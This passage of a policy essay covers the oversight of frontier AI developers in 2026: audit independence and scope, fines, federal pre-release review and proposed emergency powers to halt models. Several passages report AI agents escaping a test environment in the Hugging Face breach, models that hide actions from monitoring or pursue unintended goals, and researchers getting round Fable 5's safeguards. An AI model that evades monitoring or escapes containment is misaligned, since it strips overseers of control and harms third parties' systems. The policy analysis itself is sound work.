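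A regulator should be suspicious if a developer changes auditors after a bad report, or if findings grow milder between the draft and the final version. California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work is a start. The best evidence for a stronger remedy comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show which mattered most.

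None of the designs in the table lets a government assign the auditor. Anthropic's June 2026 framework goes partway, suggesting government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It would also let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer's conduct, except for confidential details.

An honest audit can be useless if its scope is too narrow. Signs of this are a long list of exclusions, or a report that covers the products customers use but leaves out research, contractors and tests run with safeguards off. Nearly all the breaches of 2026 would have been outside the scope of such an audit. A statute should require audits to cover at least those areas and incident reporting, and should require the auditor to state any exclusions on the first page.

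Without agreed criteria, auditors fill their reports with words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", and two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same logs. A legislature can set a few measurable criteria, such as a time limit for stopping a test. For other criteria, a regulator could have two teams audit the same control separately, compare their findings and write standards for the points on which the teams disagree. SB 813 has the state convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and these groups could organise the paired audits.

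Qualified auditors are also scarce. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" when AB 1405 was still a bill. They had an interest in delay, but they were largely right. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. If seven developers each needed a team of ten, the whole country would need only 70 people, but most of the obvious candidates already work for the developers.

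An audit team shows that it is weak if it asks the client's engineers to explain what the logs mean. Desai argues that technical evaluators know how models behave and assurance professionals know how to test controls and weigh evidence, but that neither skill is enough to assess everything. California still treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting rules, though an accounting licence doesn't show that someone can test a sandbox. The obvious solution is a team with both kinds of expert. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, which would also train the auditors.

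Someone also has to check the auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley created a public board that inspects accounting firms' work. In 2010 the board found that 46 of the 309 audits of internal controls it examined at the largest firms, or 15 percent, lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, even though those firms had settled standards, decades of experience and knew they would be inspected. California can suspend an IVO or remove an auditor from its register for poor work, but Illinois's audit clause doesn't make anyone responsible for detecting poor work.

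## Giving regulators power to correct, stop and fine

An auditor can find that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop a research run, but can't make the company change that. A regulator needs legal power to do so. Lawmakers can grant five powers, which in rising order of severity are to demand information, impose a fine, order the company to correct a control, limit a model's release, and shut the model down. The more an order burdens the company, the more evidence officials should need and the sooner a judge should be able to review it.

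### Records, penalties and repairs

Regulators need the least proof when they demand information. An American agency usually has to show only that the records are relevant to a lawful investigation, and the company can ask a judge to narrow the demand before it hands anything over. If the agency gets a vague answer, it generally has to go to court for a better one, which can take months. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can require documents from a developer, test the model itself if the documents are not enough, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers.

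To impose a fine, the government has to prove that the company broke a specific duty. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can bring the case, a court decides it, and the company can appeal as in any civil suit. In the EU, the Commission decides, but it must first hear the company and show that the breach was intentional or negligent. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

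An order to correct a control would have been a better remedy than a fine for most of the failures of 2026, but SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for financial penalties. That is probably one reason California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under older laws, which let a judge order changes. Eight states have asked a court to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to the AI writer Zvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The European Commission can order a developer to comply with the AI Act without suing, but it can demand new measures against systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern.

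An AI statute could copy the enforcement process in American workplace law. An inspector cites a hazard and sets a date for fixing it. The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation before an independent commission, and if it contests in good faith, it can usually wait for the decision before fixing the hazard. That delay is fair when the fault is a badly written procedure, but much too long when it is a test machine with an open internet connection. An AI regulator should be able to make an order take effect immediately when the fault could let a model escape.

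The order should state the required result and let the company choose the method. For the night shift, it might require somebody with authority to stop research runs to be on duty at all hours from 1 March. The regulator would have to prove that the statute or the company's own framework required this, but not that a disaster was likely. Anthropic's June framework suggests a tougher version, in which an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models until it corrects a violation. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, not on its own opinion of the risk.

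### What a fine costs a $20 billion company

State penalties are small next to the revenue of the companies they apply to. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two federal bills would impose daily fines. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. It would cap fines at $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

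The table applies these limits to a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. It applies the daily penalties to one violation that lasts 30 days.

| Rule | Maximum | Share of turnover | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
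| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $30 million | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $60 million | 0.3% | 26 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

How a court counts violations can matter more than the maximum fine for each one. If a developer hid 80 reportable incidents and the court counted each separately, California's limit would be $80 million, or 0.4 percent of turnover. If the court treated them as a single continuing failure, the limit would be $1 million. A legislature can settle this by adding a sentence to the law on how to count violations.

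Whether a fine deters a developer depends on how much the developer gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught. Suppose that skipping a required check lets a developer release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $100 million. California's fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's fine would, if the developer thought it had more than a one in six chance of paying the full $600 million.

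Small fines work when a duty is cheap and a breach is easy to see. Publishing a framework might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and anyone can notice if it's missing, so a $1 million fine is enough. A fine also comes with an official finding that the company broke the law, and that finding can cost the company more than the fine. Injured people can cite it in their own lawsuits, and business customers and insurers can read it. Directors who then ignore the problem are more likely to be found to have acted in bad faith under Delaware law.

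Small fines can also backfire. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see the fine as the price of extra child care. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a developer that takes in $1 million every 26 minutes could easily see California's penalty the same way.

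Large fines don't guarantee compliance either. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue. Its shares rose, partly because investors had expected the fine. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee on the board and regular outside assessments, which may have mattered more than the fine. Anthropic's framework supports penalties that grow with global revenue and with each repeat violation. Anthropic would itself be subject to these penalties, so it has little selfish reason to support them.

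### Federal review before release

No statute gives the US government a general power to approve AI models, but officials restricted two releases in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence.

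The order does not cover what happens when a review goes badly. It allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and the Brennan Center doubts that this is enough time for officials and developers to agree on a model's dangers and fix them. The order has no rule for a review that runs over. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticised the lack of any procedure for acting on a threat that officials find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a major developer could decline to take part.

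On 12 June, without waiting for the scheme, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, days after Fable 5 had gone on public sale. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. Anthropic cut off everybody because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

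Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The first group was around 20 business customers, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026). The executive order had told the NSA to decide which models need attention, but Commerce issued the ban on Anthropic's models and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI.

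ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The part about unspecified criteria is accurate for June. Officials had reasons, since they knew about the way around Fable 5's safeguards and thought GPT-5.6 would have "Mythos-like" abilities, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. But they published no standard for how capable a model had to be before they would step in, or for which safeguards would have been enough.

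"Regularly preventing" is harder to support, because two cases in a month aren't a regular practice and Fable 5 was already on sale. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited its release at the government's request. The executive order gave officials no power to insist, but refusing would have been risky because Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

The planned scheme may not make the criteria much clearer. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that researchers without security clearances won't know whether the model they are training will qualify for review. Secrecy is useful because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review, the deadline and the reasons for each restriction.

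### Three proposals for stopping a model

Lawmakers and one developer have proposed clearer powers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Five groups endorsed it, including ARI and the Future of Life Institute, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. These groups campaign for AI safety, so their support is little evidence of whether the bill's critics are right.

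On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would be subject to its bill if it passed, and the company had recently lost two models to a government order.

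The table compares these with the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, and ARI's own design.

| Proposal | What the government must show | Who decides | Time limits and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | That a listed incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No expiry date. The company can seek reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but must obey meanwhile |
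| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | To be settled in the bill's text | The sponsors promise due process |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The case is in court from the start |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk on a similar scale | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90. At a hearing the Secretary must justify the order, and the company can then go to court |
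| ARI's design | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | A senior official, then a judge | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |

The Kill Switch Act has the broadest trigger. An incident counts if a model causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The last condition requires no minimum harm. An office assistant that kept rescheduling meetings against instructions might qualify, and only the requirement that an order be "proportionate" would protect its developer from a shutdown. The Act does encourage milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or going back to an earlier version.

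The same Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It requires an incident to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test. Lieu's published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of such a case.

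The government could argue that the test was no longer red-teaming, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But OpenAI could reply that the test still counted as "other structured testing", which the Act doesn't define. Congress could avoid the dispute by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

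The SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority". Their announcement doesn't specify the size of the penalties or which official would issue an order. The sponsors are still taking comments on the text, so the outline is best read as a sign that members of both parties accept some power to stop a model.

#### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft would make the government go to a judge before it could halt a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended this in a statement that Zvi reproduces. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but thinks the power to halt a model needs a guard against abuse. He also said that the bar mustn't be so high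 that nobody uses the power, and that the thresholds, which come from California law, probably need review.

Zvi, who wants much stronger safety laws, replies that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also notes that officials would depend heavily on an evaluator chosen by the company, but he calls the power to halt a model's internal use a big improvement. Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which would seem to cover the Hugging Face breach. Zvi objects that the breach was too small to trigger anything under the draft's thresholds, and Commerce would certainly have struggled to show a judge a near-term risk of $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* finds a similar gap in the FRONTIER Act, which requires developers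 to report escapes but reserves its emergency orders for catastrophic risk.

In the United States, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the area at once, and the operator can appeal afterwards. A workplace inspector who finds one in a factory has to ask a judge for an order, and the judge can issue a temporary one without first hearing from the employer. An AI agent running uncontrolled on other companies' computers is more like the danger in a mine, because it can do a lot of damage in the hours before a hearing.

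Anthropic's June framework was more flexible than its draft bill. One of its options was a provisional emergency remedy that expires after a set period unless a court upholds it, which is close to ARI's design. The company seems to have become more cautious since Commerce blocked its models. It also objected to a Senate bill's provision giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to Punchbowl's unnamed sources, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*.

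### Misuse, mistakes and delay

The fear of political misuse has a recent basis. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk. Raul, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that the government was punishing the company for its views. So far, a judge in California has temporarily blocked the government's action, while an appeals court in Washington has declined to block it, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*.

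The June export order may have had nothing to do with that dispute. But two weeks later officials made only a request to OpenAI about a model they considered on par with Mythos, CNN's source told Gold. An innocent explanation for the difference is that Fable 5 was already public and had a known weakness. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether that is the real reason.

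A statute can make such favouritism harder. Anthropic's framework would hold all models of equal ability to the same standards. The FRONTIER Act would require written findings, send every emergency order to Congress and make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Without that last rule, officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls. Anthropic's draft is less clear on this point. Baker Botts reads it as barring every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls in place.

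Officials could also use safety powers to influence what models output. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that official standards and zealous auditors could push developers to suppress lawful speech, and suggests that a federal law require the standards to be content-neutral.

#### How much proof is enough

Honest officials will also make mistakes. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the evidence against Fable 5 as a narrow way around its safeguards, and cites a security executive who thought the information it produced was much more useful to defenders than attackers. OpenAI similarly objected that restricting access keeps the best tools from people who protect computer systems.

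A simple calculation supports letting officials order a short stop on thin evidence but requiring much better evidence for a long one. Suppose the $20 billion developer gets a quarter of its revenue from one model, so that a shutdown costs it about $13.7 million a day. A three-day stop would cost $41 million. If it would prevent $1 billion in damage, it is worth ordering when the chance of that damage is above about 4 percent. A 45-day stop would cost $616 million, so the chance would have to be above 60 percent. The calculation leaves out deaths and the losses of customers, such as hospitals, that rely on the model.

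Powers that are too slow also cause problems, but even a fast one wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself didn't recognise its part in the attack until a week after it ended. An emergency power would have been more useful afterwards, to keep OpenAI from running similar tests until somebody had checked the containment. A shutdown order is also nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because copies will keep running on other people's machines.

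### Stopping short of a licence

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. With the other powers in this section, the developer can go ahead until an official acts and gives reasons. A targeted law can therefore include demands for records, fines, correction orders and temporary stops without becoming a licensing system.

Compulsory testing before release is a closer case. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part in the testing, but not necessarily pass it. But if the department had no deadline, a backlog would hold up a release just as a refusal would.

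Merger law offers a way around this. Companies planning a large American merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies can go ahead. To block the deal permanently, officials must persuade a judge. Congress could make the 30-day preview in Trump's order compulsory on the same terms, which would also settle what happens when a review runs over. Congress would have to pay for enough testers to use the 30 days well.

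The customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 were already a licence in practice, because each customer had to wait for approval. Temporary stops could also become a licence in practice. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce renew a 90-day order on a new finding, so a Secretary who kept making new findings could hold a model back for years. Congress could prevent that by requiring a judge to approve every renewal.
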